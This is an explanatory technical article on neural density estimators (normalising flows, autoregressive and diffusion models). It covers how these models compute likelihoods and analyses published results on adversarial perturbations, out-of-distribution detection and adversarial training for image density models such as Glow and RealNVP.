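# The robustness of normalising flows and other neural density estimators to adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

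## How a neural network assigns a density to an input

A density estimator is a model that returns a probability density for any input, or a probability when the data are discrete. Histograms and fitted bell curves do this for a few variables. Neural density estimators use a neural network to do it for inputs with thousands of variables, such as images. An optimiser trains the network by maximum likelihood, adjusting its weights to raise the average log-likelihood of the training examples. The log-likelihood of an input is the logarithm of the density that the model gives it.

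People flag low-density inputs as unusual. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) gives the example of anomaly detection in medical images, where a manipulated score could lead to a false diagnosis. People also fit densities to the output of scientific simulators, an application that *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray, 2017) lists. Others classify inputs by fitting a density to each class and choosing the class whose density is highest for the input. All these uses require the density to be meaningful on inputs outside the training set, although maximum likelihood fits it using only the training inputs.

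Many generative models can't compute the exact density of an input. Generative adversarial networks produce samples without a likelihood, and variational autoencoders give only a lower bound on it. Papamakarios and colleagues identify normalising flows and autoregressive models as the two main families that are both flexible and able to return an exact density.

### The change-of-variables formula

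A normalising flow is an invertible network that maps an input x to a vector z of the same size, where z follows a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of x then follows from bookkeeping. Take a tiny box around x with volume V. The network carries it to a tiny slanted box around z with volume |det dz/dx| · V. Here dz/dx is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the network stretches volume at that point. Both boxes hold the same points, so they hold the same probability:

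p(x) · V = p(z) · |det dz/dx| · V

Cancel V and take logarithms:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det dz/dx|

An input can therefore get a high density because its z lies near the centre of the Gaussian, or because the network expands volume around it, or both. The two terms oppose each other in training. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* that the first term pushes the network to map data to vectors of small norm, while the second discourages it from collapsing neighbouring inputs onto one another.

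The obstacle is cost. Computing the determinant of a general matrix takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of its size, and a small colour image already has 3,072 values. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, got around this with the affine coupling layer. It splits the input into two parts, a and b, copies the first and rescales and shifts the second:

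y_a = x_a

y_b = x_b · exp(s(x_a)) + t(x_a)

Here s and t are neural networks that take only x_a as input. Since y_a does not depend on x_b, the Jacobian is lower triangular, and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. These are ones for the copied part and the values exp(s) for the rest, so the log-determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. The derivatives of s and t are below the diagonal and do not affect the determinant, so both networks can be arbitrarily complex. Inverting the layer does not require inverting either network, because x_b = (y_b − t(y_a)) · exp(−s(y_a)).

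For a two-dimensional example, let x = (1, 2) and suppose the networks return s(1) = 0.5 and t(1) = −1. Then y = (1, 2 · e^0.5 − 1) = (1, 2.30). If this is the only layer, z = y, and the log-density of z under a standard Gaussian is −log 2π − (1² + 2.30²)/2 = −4.98. Adding the log-determinant, s(1) = 0.5, gives log p(x) = −4.48.

One coupling layer leaves half the input unchanged, so Dinh and colleagues' RealNVP stacks many layers and alternates which half changes. The log-determinants of the layers add up. Kingma and Dhariwal's *Glow* (2018) replaces RealNVP's fixed reordering of the channels between coupling layers with a learned mixing. Its CIFAR-10 comparisons used 32 of these mixing and coupling steps at each of three scales, or 96 in all. Each step has a scale network whose output depends on the input and enters the log-likelihood directly.

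### One value at a time

Autoregressive models avoid the Jacobian. The chain rule of probability splits any joint distribution into a product of conditionals, so that

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

and the network only has to predict each value from the ones before it. PixelRNN and PixelCNN, from van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, go through an image row by row, and within each pixel through red, green and blue. For each colour value they output a table of 256 probabilities.

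Such a table does not encode the fact that brightness 127 is next to brightness 128. PixelCNN++, by Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), replaces it with a mixture of a few smooth bell-shaped curves (logistic distributions) and takes the probability of the value 128 to be the area under the mixture between 127.5 and 128.5. The network can compute all the conditionals of an existing image in parallel, but generating a new image is slow because the pixels must be sampled one at a time.

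An autoregressive model with Gaussian conditionals is also a normalising flow. If the i-th conditional has mean μᵢ and standard deviation exp(αᵢ), both computed from the earlier values, then uᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) · exp(−αᵢ) should be standard Gaussian noise. The map from x to u is invertible, and its Jacobian is triangular with a log-determinant of minus the sum of the αᵢ. Papamakarios and colleagues stack several of these models to form the masked autoregressive flow, and show that RealNVP's coupling layer is a special case of it. Their flow is more flexible than RealNVP but needs one pass per dimension to generate an input, although it computes a density in one pass. RealNVP needs only one pass for either.

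### Continuous flows and diffusion models

Instead of using separate layers, a flow can move a point continuously from x to z along a differential equation dz/dt = g(z, t), where g is a neural network. The log-determinant then becomes an integral over time of the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix ∂g/∂z. FFJORD, by Grathwohl, Chen and colleagues (2018), estimates the trace with random vectors (Hutchinson's estimator), which gives an unbiased estimate of the log-density and puts no restriction on the network's architecture.

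Diffusion models, the family behind many image generators, enter by this route. They learn to remove noise from images, and what they learn amounts to the score, the gradient of the log-density of the data at each noise level. Generation normally involves fresh randomness at every step. But *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) introduced a deterministic counterpart, the probability flow equation, which produces the same distribution at every noise level:

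dx/dt = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log pₜ(x)

Here f and g are fixed functions that describe how the noise enters (this g is not the network of the previous paragraph), and the trained network's output replaces the gradient. This is a continuous flow, so it gives a log-likelihood for any input.

People often call that likelihood "exact", but it is exact only for the distribution that the equation defines, which may not be close to the distribution of the data. Fitting it by maximum likelihood would mean solving the equation at every training step, which *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) describes as potentially prohibitive for large models, so practitioners usually train the score instead. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) points out that when the learned score is imperfect, a low score-matching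 loss does not guarantee that the density from the equation is close to the true one.

### Why pixels need added noise

Flows return densities for continuous data, but stored pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A continuous model can put a narrow spike on each of these 256 numbers. If the spikes share the probability equally and each is 0.001 wide, each has a height of about 3.9, a thousand times the density of a model that spreads its probability evenly over the range. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, warn that narrowing the spikes can make the log-likelihood arbitrarily high, even on test images, without the model learning anything about what images look like.

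The standard fix is dequantisation, which adds uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value so that the data fill the gaps between whole numbers. Theis and colleagues also show that the resulting score is a lower bound on a proper discrete log-probability. Let Q(x) be the total probability that the model places on the unit cell above the stored image x. By Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average), the average log-density over the cell can't exceed log Q(x). Since Q(x) is at most 1, no spike can push this average above zero. Using the bound can worsen the score, however. When Salimans and colleagues replaced the rounding in PixelCNN++ with added noise and changed nothing else, the score on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, went from 2.92 to 3.11 bits per dimension.

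### Bits per dimension

Bits per dimension is the negative log-likelihood in bits (logarithm to base 2) divided by the number of input values. A lower score means the input is more probable under the model. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a score of 3.4 bits per dimension is a negative log-likelihood of about 10,400 bits, or 7,200 nats (the same quantity with natural logarithms). An ideal lossless compressor built on the model would produce a file of roughly 10,400 bits, compared with 24,576 bits for the uncompressed image at 8 bits per value.

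A small difference in bits per dimension corresponds to a huge difference in probability. On CIFAR-10, RealNVP achieves 3.49 bits per dimension and Glow achieves 3.35. Over the 3,072 dimensions of an image, the gap of 0.14 adds up to 430 bits, so Glow assigns a typical test image a probability about 2^430 times higher.

A model can have a good average log-likelihood and still put most of its probability on noise. Theis and colleagues show this by mixing an excellent model with white noise so that 99% of the samples are noise. The log-likelihood of any real image drops by at most log 100, which is 4.6 nats out of thousands and too small to notice in a benchmark table. Test scores therefore reveal very little about where else a model has put its probability. In the PixelCNN++ paper, Salimans and colleagues limited the network's view to a patch of 11 by 5 pixels. The samples lost their global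 structure, but the score worsened only from 2.92 to 3.11 bits per dimension. The log-likelihood of a small photograph therefore seems to depend mostly on the fit between neighbouring pixels.

### From RealNVP to TarFlow

Research on flows boomed, then slowed. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, dates the slowdown to around 2021 and 2022, when diffusion and transformer models took over image generation. Research on flows picked up again in 2025 with TarFlow, by Zhai and colleagues at Apple. The table gives bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

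| Model | Year | Type | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet 64×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | 2016 | flow with coupling layers | 3.49 | 3.98 |
| PixelCNN++ | 2017 | autoregressive model | 2.92 | – |
| Glow | 2018 | flow with coupling layers | 3.35 | 3.81 |
| TarFlow | 2025 | autoregressive flow | – | 2.99 |

TarFlow is a masked autoregressive flow in which a transformer, the architecture used in large language models, computes the means and scales. The model processes small patches of pixels instead of single values and reverses the order of the patches between blocks. The version in the table uses patches of 2 by 2 pixels and eight blocks of eight attention layers each. It was the first model to get below 3 bits per dimension on this benchmark.

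Zhai and colleagues used ordinary dequantisation noise to get that likelihood, but when they generated images from a model trained this way, they had constant numerical trouble and got no sensible output. They suspect that such narrow noise makes the map ill-conditioned, so that tiny changes on one side become very large on the other. To get good samples, they instead trained with Gaussian noise more than ten times as wide.

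TarFlow's successors have gone further in that direction. iTARFlow, the iterative version presented in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), is trained across a range of noise levels, so its density describes noisy images rather than clean ones. STARFlow runs the flow on the compressed output of an autoencoder. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026) leaves out the autoencoder because it would prevent the exact density calculations needed for molecules. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) still treats TarFlow as the state of the art among flow architectures, but for its sample fidelity and scalability. The field has largely aimed to generate better images, which is a different goal from assigning a trustworthy density to a given input.

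Most of the robustness evidence concerns the older models. Pope and colleagues attacked Glow and RealNVP, and even *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) used Glow and PixelCNN++, along with a diffusion model and others. TarFlow keeps the basic operation of the older flows, a shift and an exponential scale computed from other parts of the input, so the older findings are a reasonable first guess for it, though the numbers could differ a great deal.

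### What it means to attack a density

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to move the model's output as far as possible. The size of the change is usually limited by a budget, epsilon. Under the L2 norm, the size is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Under the L-infinity norm, it is the largest change to any single value. An L-infinity budget of 8 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255 lets every value move by up to 8, about 3% of the range, which is hard to see. Moving all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8 gives an L2 length of about 443, so the two norms are not interchangeable.

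The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent. To lower the log-likelihood under an L-infinity budget, the attacker repeats one update:

x ← Proj( x − α · sign(∇ log p(x)) )

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the log-likelihood. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value a small step α in the opposite direction, which is the best step when the change to each value is limited separately. The projection then clips any value that differs from the original by more than epsilon. Attacks on classifiers use the same loop with the classification loss. Pope and colleagues used the log-likelihood instead, lowering it for ordinary photographs and raising it for random noise, and found Glow and RealNVP extremely sensitive to both attacks. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one because the loop can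 miss worse perturbations than the one it finds.

Sensitivity to small changes is easily confused with two other ways a density can fail. One is giving high density to unfamiliar inputs, which a model can do even if it is stable under small changes. The test for this involves no attacker. It checks whether the model gives lower density to inputs from another distribution, called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, than to familiar ones. The usual summary is the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD input. A perfect detector gets 100% and random guessing gets 50%. A figure well below 50% means that OOD inputs tend to score higher than familiar ones. This can happen with models trained on CIFAR-10, which can give higher density to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 images.

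A discriminative classifier models the probability of the class given the input, p(y | x), directly. A generative classifier models the density of the input given each class, p(x | y), and uses Bayes' rule to pick the class with the largest log p(x | y) + log p(y). Its decision depends only on how this sum differs between classes. In a ten-class problem, a perturbation that lowers every log p(x | y) by 1,000 nats lowers the input's overall log-likelihood by the same amount but does not change the decision. A perturbation that shifts two of them by a few nats in opposite directions can flip the label while barely changing the overall log-likelihood.

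Those differences are also a very small part of what the model learns. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to can save at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, on average, out of roughly 9,000 bits for a CIFAR-10 image under PixelCNN++. When Salimans and colleagues gave their model the class labels, its score worsened slightly, from 2.92 to 2.94 bits per dimension, which they attributed to overfitting.

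## Why a small change can move a density a long way: the Gaussian case

The simplest normalising flow is a single linear map. If z is standard Gaussian and x = Az + μ, then x is also Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance matrix K = AAᵀ. Pope and colleagues analysed this flow before attacking any deep model, because here the worst perturbation has a formula. The log-likelihood of an input is

log p(x) = C − ½ log |K| − ½ (x − μ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (x − μ)

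where C is a constant and |K| is the determinant of K. Only the last term depends on x. A linear map stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, so the attacker can't exploit the log-determinant, as they could in Glow.

The last term is simpler when written using the eigenvectors of K, which are perpendicular directions in which the data vary independently. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along the i-th direction. Let U be the matrix with the eigenvectors as columns, and let c = Uᵀ(μ − x), the vector from the input to the mean in these coordinates. The last term is then −½ Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ. This divides each squared distance by the variance in that direction, so a deviation of a given size lowers the log-density most where the data vary least.

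### The worst perturbation

At the mean, where c is zero, a step δ lowers the log-density by ½ Σ δᵢ²/λᵢ nats. If the attacker's step has a fixed length ε, so that Σ δᵢ² = ε², the log-density falls most when the whole step is along the direction with the smallest variance. The drop is then ε²/(2λ_min).

A two-dimensional Gaussian with variances 1 and 0.0001 along its axes has standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. A step of 0.05 from the mean along the wide axis lowers the log-density by 0.05²/2 = 0.00125 nats. The same step along the narrow axis is five standard deviations long and lowers the log-density by 12.5 nats, which divides the density by about 270,000.

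If the Gaussian is spherical, with variance σ² in every direction, the log-likelihood depends only on the distance r from the mean. The attacker therefore moves the input straight outwards, and a step of length ε lowers the log-likelihood by (2rε + ε²)/(2σ²). In D dimensions, a typical sample has r close to σ√D. With 3,072 dimensions, a step of one standard deviation lowers the log-likelihood by about 56 nats, which is less than 0.03 bits per dimension. A small step can lower the density a lot only if the Gaussian has very little variance in some direction.

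In general the worst step combines the two effects. Pope and colleagues find it with a Lagrange multiplier η, a number that enforces the budget. Setting the derivative to zero along each axis gives

δᵢ = −cᵢ / (2ηλᵢ − 1)

where η has to satisfy

Σ cᵢ² / (2ηλᵢ − 1)² = ε² and 2ηλᵢ ≥ 1 for every i

(This uses the definition of c from the proof in the paper's appendix. The theorem statement has c = UᵀK, which is a matrix and looks like a mistake.) The inequality makes every denominator positive, so the step points away from the mean along every axis. The denominator is smallest on the narrowest axis, so the step is largest there relative to cᵢ.

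The inequality also rules out other solutions of the equation, including steps towards the mean. The problem is a version of the trust-region subproblem in optimisation, and *On denoising modulo 1 samples of a function* (2017) gives matching conditions as necessary and sufficient for the best step of a fixed length. The formula does not apply at the mean, where every cᵢ is zero. This is an instance of the "hard case" defined in *Local Nonglobal Minima for Solving Large Scale Extended Trust Region Subproblems* (2015). As already derived, the best step from the mean uses the whole budget along the narrowest axis, in either direction.

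For inputs away from the mean, the optimal step is still almost entirely along the narrow axis. In the two-dimensional example, take an input one standard deviation out on both axes, at (1, 0.01) from the mean. With ε = 0.05, the equation gives 2η ≈ 12,000 and a step of about (0.00008, 0.05), which lowers the log-likelihood by 17.5 nats. Moving the same distance straight outwards would lower it by only 0.10 nats. The attacker hardly needs the formula, because the gradient of the log-likelihood at this input is 100 times larger along the narrow axis than along the wide one, and a single gradient step of the same length lowers the log-likelihood by almost exactly as much as the optimal step.

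Part of this carries over to deep flows. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Scale Architectures Matter*, consider a map from x to z that never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, its Lipschitz constant. A step of length ε then moves z by at most Lε, and lowers log p(z) by at most

Lε‖z‖ + L²ε²/2

(Their lemma omits L² from the last term, apparently a misprint.) For the linear flow, L is 1/√λ_min, or 100 in the example, and at the mean the bound is exactly the 12.5 nats computed above. But Xia and colleagues say that affine coupling layers, used in RealNVP and Glow, make this Lipschitz property unattainable. The bound also omits the log-determinant.

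So the problem is probably worse than the Gaussian case suggests. Doubling ε can at most quadruple a Gaussian's worst-case loss, but when Pope and colleagues doubled the L-infinity budget of their attacks on Glow from 2 to 4, the loss grew about thirtyfold.

### Raising a density is harder than lowering it

A Gaussian's density is highest at its mean, so no perturbation can raise a sample's log-density more than moving it there. This move adds ½ Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ nats, where cᵢ is the sample's offset from the mean along the i-th principal axis and λᵢ is the variance along that axis. For samples drawn from the Gaussian, each cᵢ²/λᵢ averages 1 whatever the variances are, so the expected gain in D dimensions is D/2 nats. For 3,072 dimensions that is 1,536 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension.

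An attacker can lower the log-likelihood without limit, because it falls with the square of the distance from the mean. Along an axis with a standard deviation of 0.01, a step of 0.55 from the mean lowers it by about 1,536 nats, the most that a typical sample could gain.

An unfamiliar input may start with a density far below that of typical samples, so its density can rise much more than theirs. The ceiling doesn't protect a detector, because the attacker only has to raise the input's density to the level of familiar data, which is below the ceiling.

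### Narrow directions in images

A common view is that real images lie near a thin, curved surface in pixel space, because nearly every arbitrary combination of pixel values looks like noise. The intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe a position on that surface. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates this number at between 26 and 43 for ImageNet photographs with 150,528 values each.

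Estimates of intrinsic dimension are not very reliable as exact numbers. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to the same images of the handwritten digit 1 and got estimates from 8 to 85, all far below the 784 pixels in each image.

A flow can't represent an infinitely thin surface, so it learns a smeared-out version with some probability off the surface, as *Flows for simultaneous manifold learning and density estimation* (2020) describes. The thickness of the smear plays the same role as the Gaussian's width along its narrow axis. Making the smear thinner raises the likelihood, and *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) explains that the density can diverge to infinity along the whole surface even when the model has learned the wrong distribution on it. In practice this makes the Jacobian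 numerically singular, according to *Principal Component Density Estimation for Scenario Generation Using Normalizing Flows* (2021).

Dequantisation noise limits how much a small change can lower the log-density, at least for a linear flow. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 adds a variance of 1/12 in every direction, so the fitted Gaussian has at least that much variance in any direction, and a step of length ε from the mean lowers the log-density by at most 6ε² nats. Changing each of 3,072 values by one brightness level, which nobody would see, gives ε² = 3,072, so the log-density could still fall by 8.7 bits per dimension. It would fall this far only if the images themselves had no variance in the direction of the change.

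CIFAR-10 images vary little in most directions. *What Time Is It?* (2026) finds that 217 of the 3,072 principal directions carry 95% of the variance, though a table in the same paper gives 99 instead of 217. With the 217 figure, the average variance of the leading directions is about 250 times that of the remaining 2,855. Under a Gaussian, a step of a given length from the mean therefore lowers the log-density about 250 times as much along a direction with the smaller average variance as along one with the larger. There is no sharp boundary between the two groups. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) fits a power law with exponent 1.29 to the 100 largest variances, which makes the hundredth about 380 times smaller than the first.

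*Image generation with shortest path diffusion* (2023) models the directions as waves across the image, with variance inversely proportional to the square of their frequency. The low-variance directions are therefore fine patterns, such as a checkerboard in which neighbouring pixels alternate. Adding a faint pattern of this kind to a photograph can greatly lower its density.

An attacker can raise an image's density by smoothing it, which removes its components along the narrow directions. Under a Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10, removing the components along all 2,855 narrow directions would gain 1,430 nats on average, or 93% of the 1,536 nats gained by moving the image all the way to the mean. The change would account for only about 5% of the squared distance to the mean.

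Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, found something similar without assuming a Gaussian. They trained a network to estimate the log-density of ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They then ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent and 1,000 of descent from each of ten images, limited only by the range of pixel values. Ascent generally made the images smoother and raised their log-density by at most 2.7 bits per dimension, while descent made them noisier and lowered it by up to 14.8.

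However, the results depended heavily on an image's starting density. For the four least probable images, ascent gained at least as much as descent lost. The starting densities spanned 16 bits per dimension, but the descents all ended within a band about 2.4 wide, so the loss depended mostly on how high an image started. Ascent gained nothing on the five most probable images, but the numerics were unstable there, so the maximum reachable density may be higher than these results suggest.

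A gain of 2.7 bits is well above the Gaussian's 0.72. The log densities of the ImageNet test images that Guth and colleagues scored span 11.4 bits per dimension, whereas samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian all have nearly the same density. They also dispute the idea of one thin surface. They found few directions in which the density stays high around a picture with a plain background, but nearly as many as there are pixels around a densely textured one. If they are right, the number of narrow directions varies between images and is highest for plain ones.

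### What adversarial training does to a Gaussian

Adversarial training is training on inputs perturbed against the current model. Pope and colleagues work out its effect on a spherical Gaussian with n dimensions. Measure all distances in standard deviations. The attack moves each sample from distance r to distance r + ε, straight outwards. By symmetry the mean stays where it is. The new variance in each direction is the average squared distance divided by n, and since r² averages n, this is

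(n + 2ε E[r] + ε²) / n = 1 + α, with α = (2ε E[r] + ε²) / n

The average distance E[r] is √2 · Γ((n+1)/2) / Γ(n/2), which is slightly less than √n (Γ is the gamma function). So the retrained model is a wider version of the same Gaussian.

For n = 10 and ε = 1, E[r] is 3.08 and α is 0.72. Before retraining, the attack costs (2 × 3.08 + 1)/2 = 3.6 nats on average. Retraining divides this by 1.72, leaving 2.1. The price is that the model is now too wide for unperturbed data, whose average log-likelihood drops by

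(n/2) · [log(1 + α) + 1/(1 + α) − 1] = 0.6 nats

The sensitivity fell by 1.5 nats, of which 0.6 came from scoring clean inputs lower and only 0.9 from scoring perturbed inputs higher. Widening the Gaussian further lowers the scores of clean inputs more for each nat of sensitivity removed. At five times the original variance, the attack would lower the log-density by 0.7 nats, but clean inputs would score 4.0 nats lower than under the original Gaussian.

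In high dimensions, the training hardly changes a spherical Gaussian. With n = 3,072 and ε = 1, α is only 0.036, and the attack lowers the log-density by 54 nats after training, compared with 56 before.

A thin Gaussian benefits far more. *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation* (Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2018) solves a closely related problem for any covariance. It finds the Gaussian with the best worst-case likelihood when an adversary may replace the data distribution with any Gaussian within a given Wasserstein distance (the root-mean-square distance that samples must move to turn one distribution into the other). This limits how far samples move on average, whereas Pope and colleagues limit each sample separately.

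The solution keeps the same axes and increases the smallest variances by the largest factor. With variances 1 and 0.0001 and a radius of 0.05, the variances become about 1.006 and 0.0036. A step of 0.05 from the mean along the narrow axis now lowers the log-density by 0.35 nats instead of 12.5, while clean inputs lose 1.3 nats on average. This trade-off is much better than in the spherical case, and it suggests that a model of images could become a good deal more stable by giving up some precision about fine patterns.

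### Do further rounds help?

Pope and colleagues say that m rounds of training multiply the variance by (1 + α)^m, though this compounding is doubtful. They use the claim to prove that enough rounds will, with high probability, push the loss from any perturbation within the budget below any chosen level.

In each round, adversarial training normally perturbs the original clean data against the latest model. For a spherical Gaussian, the worst direction is straight outwards however wide the model is, so the second round produces the same perturbed samples as the first, and the same fit. The variance therefore stops at 1 + α, and in the ten-dimensional example the average sensitivity stays at 2.1 nats. The robust solution of Nguyen and colleagues is close to this, with a variance of 1.73 for ten dimensions and a radius of one standard deviation.

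The variance does keep growing if each round perturbs the samples already perturbed in the previous round. But with a fixed ε, each sample is 2ε further out after two rounds, which gives a variance of 2.63 instead of 1.72² = 2.95. After many rounds the variance grows as m², which is much slower than exponential growth. It would follow the formula exactly only if the trainer drew fresh samples from the widened Gaussian each round and enlarged ε in proportion. The trainer would then be defending against ever larger attacks on data less and less like the original, and the clean likelihood would keep falling.

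### One perturbation for every input

So far the attacker has tailored each perturbation to its input. A universal perturbation is a single vector δ that the attacker adds to every input. Its average cost is

E[δᵀK⁻¹(x − μ)] + ½ δᵀK⁻¹δ

The first term is zero because the deviations x − μ average out. The remaining term is the drop in log-density caused by a step from the mean, so the best universal perturbation is again a step of the maximum allowed size along the narrowest axis.

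A universal step is weak against a spherical Gaussian. In ten dimensions, a step of one standard deviation lowers the log-density by 0.5 nats, compared with 3.6 for steps tailored to each input. But in the thin two-dimensional example the drop is 12.5 nats on average, about three quarters of what tailored steps achieve. Fewer than 1% of inputs gain density, namely those that started more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean on the side opposite the step. In such cases an attacker can compute one faint pattern in advance and achieve most of the reduction without seeing the input.

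Pope and colleagues show that retraining on the shifted inputs doesn't help. Adding the same vector δ to every training example moves the mean by δ and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the retrained model's narrow axis is as narrow as before. If the attacker adds δ once more to the shifted data, the loss is again 12.5 nats.

To attack clean data, the attacker now has to subtract δ instead of adding it. Clean inputs already score 12.5 nats lower under the shifted model, and adding δ would move them to the new centre. Subtracting δ puts them twice as far from that centre and lowers their score by another 37.5 nats.

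This failure depends on the defender always training on the same shift. If the defender instead adds δ to half the training inputs and subtracts it from the other half, the mean does not change and the variance along the narrow axis rises from 0.0001 to 0.0026. The universal step then lowers the log-density by about 0.5 nats.

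## Attacks on the densities of trained models

The attacks by Pope and colleagues on Glow and RealNVP provide most of the direct evidence on how much a small perturbation to an input can change the density that a trained flow assigns to it.

### Lowering the density of photographs

Glow's average score on clean CIFAR-10 images is 3.4 bits per dimension. The table shows the average score after an attack that may change each value by up to ε brightness levels. The last column gives the most that a linear flow fitted to dequantised data could lose on a typical input. Dequantisation noise guarantees a variance of at least 1/12, so this maximum is √12·ε + 6ε² nats per dimension.

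| ε | Glow's score after the attack | Increase over the clean score | Largest increase for a linear flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 11 | 45 |
| 4 | 320 | 320 | 160 |
| 8 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | 590 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 brightness levels would score 8 bits per dimension on every image. Glow assigns far lower probability than this uniform model to photographs perturbed at ε = 2, a change of less than 1% of the brightness range.

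The first two rows fit the Gaussian case quite well, since doubling ε from 1 to 2 multiplies the loss by 3.7, just under the Gaussian limit of four. At ε = 4 the average loss is twice the maximum possible for a linear flow, and at ε = 8 it is thousands of times larger.

The affine coupling layers are a likely cause. Suppose a perturbation raises the log-scale output of the scale network by 0.1 in each of 80 layers. A value that would have ended one standard deviation from zero then ends e⁸, or about 3,000, standard deviations away. The Gaussian log-density falls by 4.4 million nats for that one value, while the log-determinant rises by only 8. Because the scales multiply across layers and the Gaussian log-density depends on the square of the final value, a modest change in each layer can greatly reduce the density.

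However, 2.0 million is an average, and a few extreme images may account for nearly all of it. The example photograph that opens the paper reaches only 150 bits per dimension at ε = 8, which is less than half the average at ε = 4 and well within what a linear flow could lose. If 999 of 1,000 images scored 150 and the other scored 2 billion, the average would be 2.0 million. A median would show whether most images score far below the average.

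Pope and colleagues also report that likelihoods became numerically unstable at ε = 8 and above, with values as large as 10¹⁶. No realistic test set is big enough to average one such value down to 2.0 million, so those values presumably come from other runs. Still, the last row of the table is best read as showing that the density collapsed, without attaching much meaning to the exact number. The results for ε = 1 and 2 are more informative because they are large enough to ruin an anomaly detector and don't depend on arithmetic near the limits of what a computer can represent.

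The attack also succeeded against RealNVP and against Glow trained on LSUN, a large collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Pope and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps for RealNVP and found that the score was still rising after 50. The published RealNVP figures are therefore lower bounds on the damage an attacker could do with the same ε and more computing time.

### How much of the damage random noise would do

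Any noise lowers the density of a photograph, so some of the drop under attack might not come from the attacker's choice of direction. Pope and colleagues included uniform random noise as a baseline for this reason. An experiment in *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Li and Kluger, 2022) helps quantify the effect of random noise. Li and Kluger moved every pixel value up or down by one brightness level at random and scored the results under several published models.

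On CIFAR-10, Flow++ went from 3.09 to 4.08 bits per dimension and DenseFlow from 2.98 to 4.02, an increase of about 1.0 each. The attack on Glow with ε = 1 added 2.9 bits per dimension. The inputs were changed by about the same amount in both cases, so choosing the direction of the change, as the attack does, roughly triples the increase if the newer flows are comparable to Glow.

Li and Kluger seem too harsh in treating the loss of 1.0 as evidence that the models are brittle, because much of it could come from the bits needed to describe the noise. A random choice between up and down carries one bit of information per value, and a compressor that stored the noisy image exactly might have to store that bit too. When Li and Kluger instead changed each value with probability one half, the noise carried 1.5 bits per value and the flows lost only about 0.8.

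In their comparison of models, the Sparse Transformer, an autoregressive model, beats PixelCNN++ by 0.12 bits per dimension on clean CIFAR-10 images. Changing half the values by one level shrinks this lead to 0.02. Much of the progress on this benchmark seems to have come from predicting the last bit of each pixel value, which an invisible perturbation destroys.

### Making noise look likely

Pope and colleagues also ran the attack in reverse, raising the log-likelihood of random-noise images. In their example, the noise reaches 4.2 bits per dimension, only 0.8 worse than the average photograph.

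An image with that score would probably get past a detector. The PixelCNN in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) had an average score of 3.02 on CIFAR-10 test images, and about 1% of clean images scored worse than 4.68. If Glow's scores have a similar spread, many real photographs score worse than the attacked noise.

Attacks that raise the density of noise face a limit that holds for any model. The probabilities of all possible images add up to 1, so at most 2^(4.2 × 3,072) of the 2^(8 × 3,072) possible images can score 4.2 or lower. An attacker who moves each value by up to ε levels can reach at most (2ε + 1)^3,072 neighbours of a given image. For a typical image of uniform noise to have a neighbour that scores 4.2, log₂(2ε + 1) must therefore be at least 3.8, so ε must be at least 7. With ε = 2, no attack could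 bring typical uniform noise below 5.7. There is no comparable limit on lowering a photograph's density.

### Hybrid adversarial training

Pope and colleagues trained Glow on equal parts clean and attacked images to make it more stable, a method they call hybrid adversarial training. In the Gaussian case, this adds half as much variance as purely adversarial training, so clean inputs lose less density.

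On CIFAR-10, the hybrid model scores 3.6 bits per dimension on clean images and 5.9 on images attacked with ε = 8. Glow with ordinary training scores 3.4 on clean images and 2.0 million on the attacked ones. The hybrid model is more stable at ε = 8 than the ordinary one is at ε = 1. On clean images, it is 0.2 bits per dimension worse than the ordinary model, somewhat more than the gap between Glow and RealNVP.

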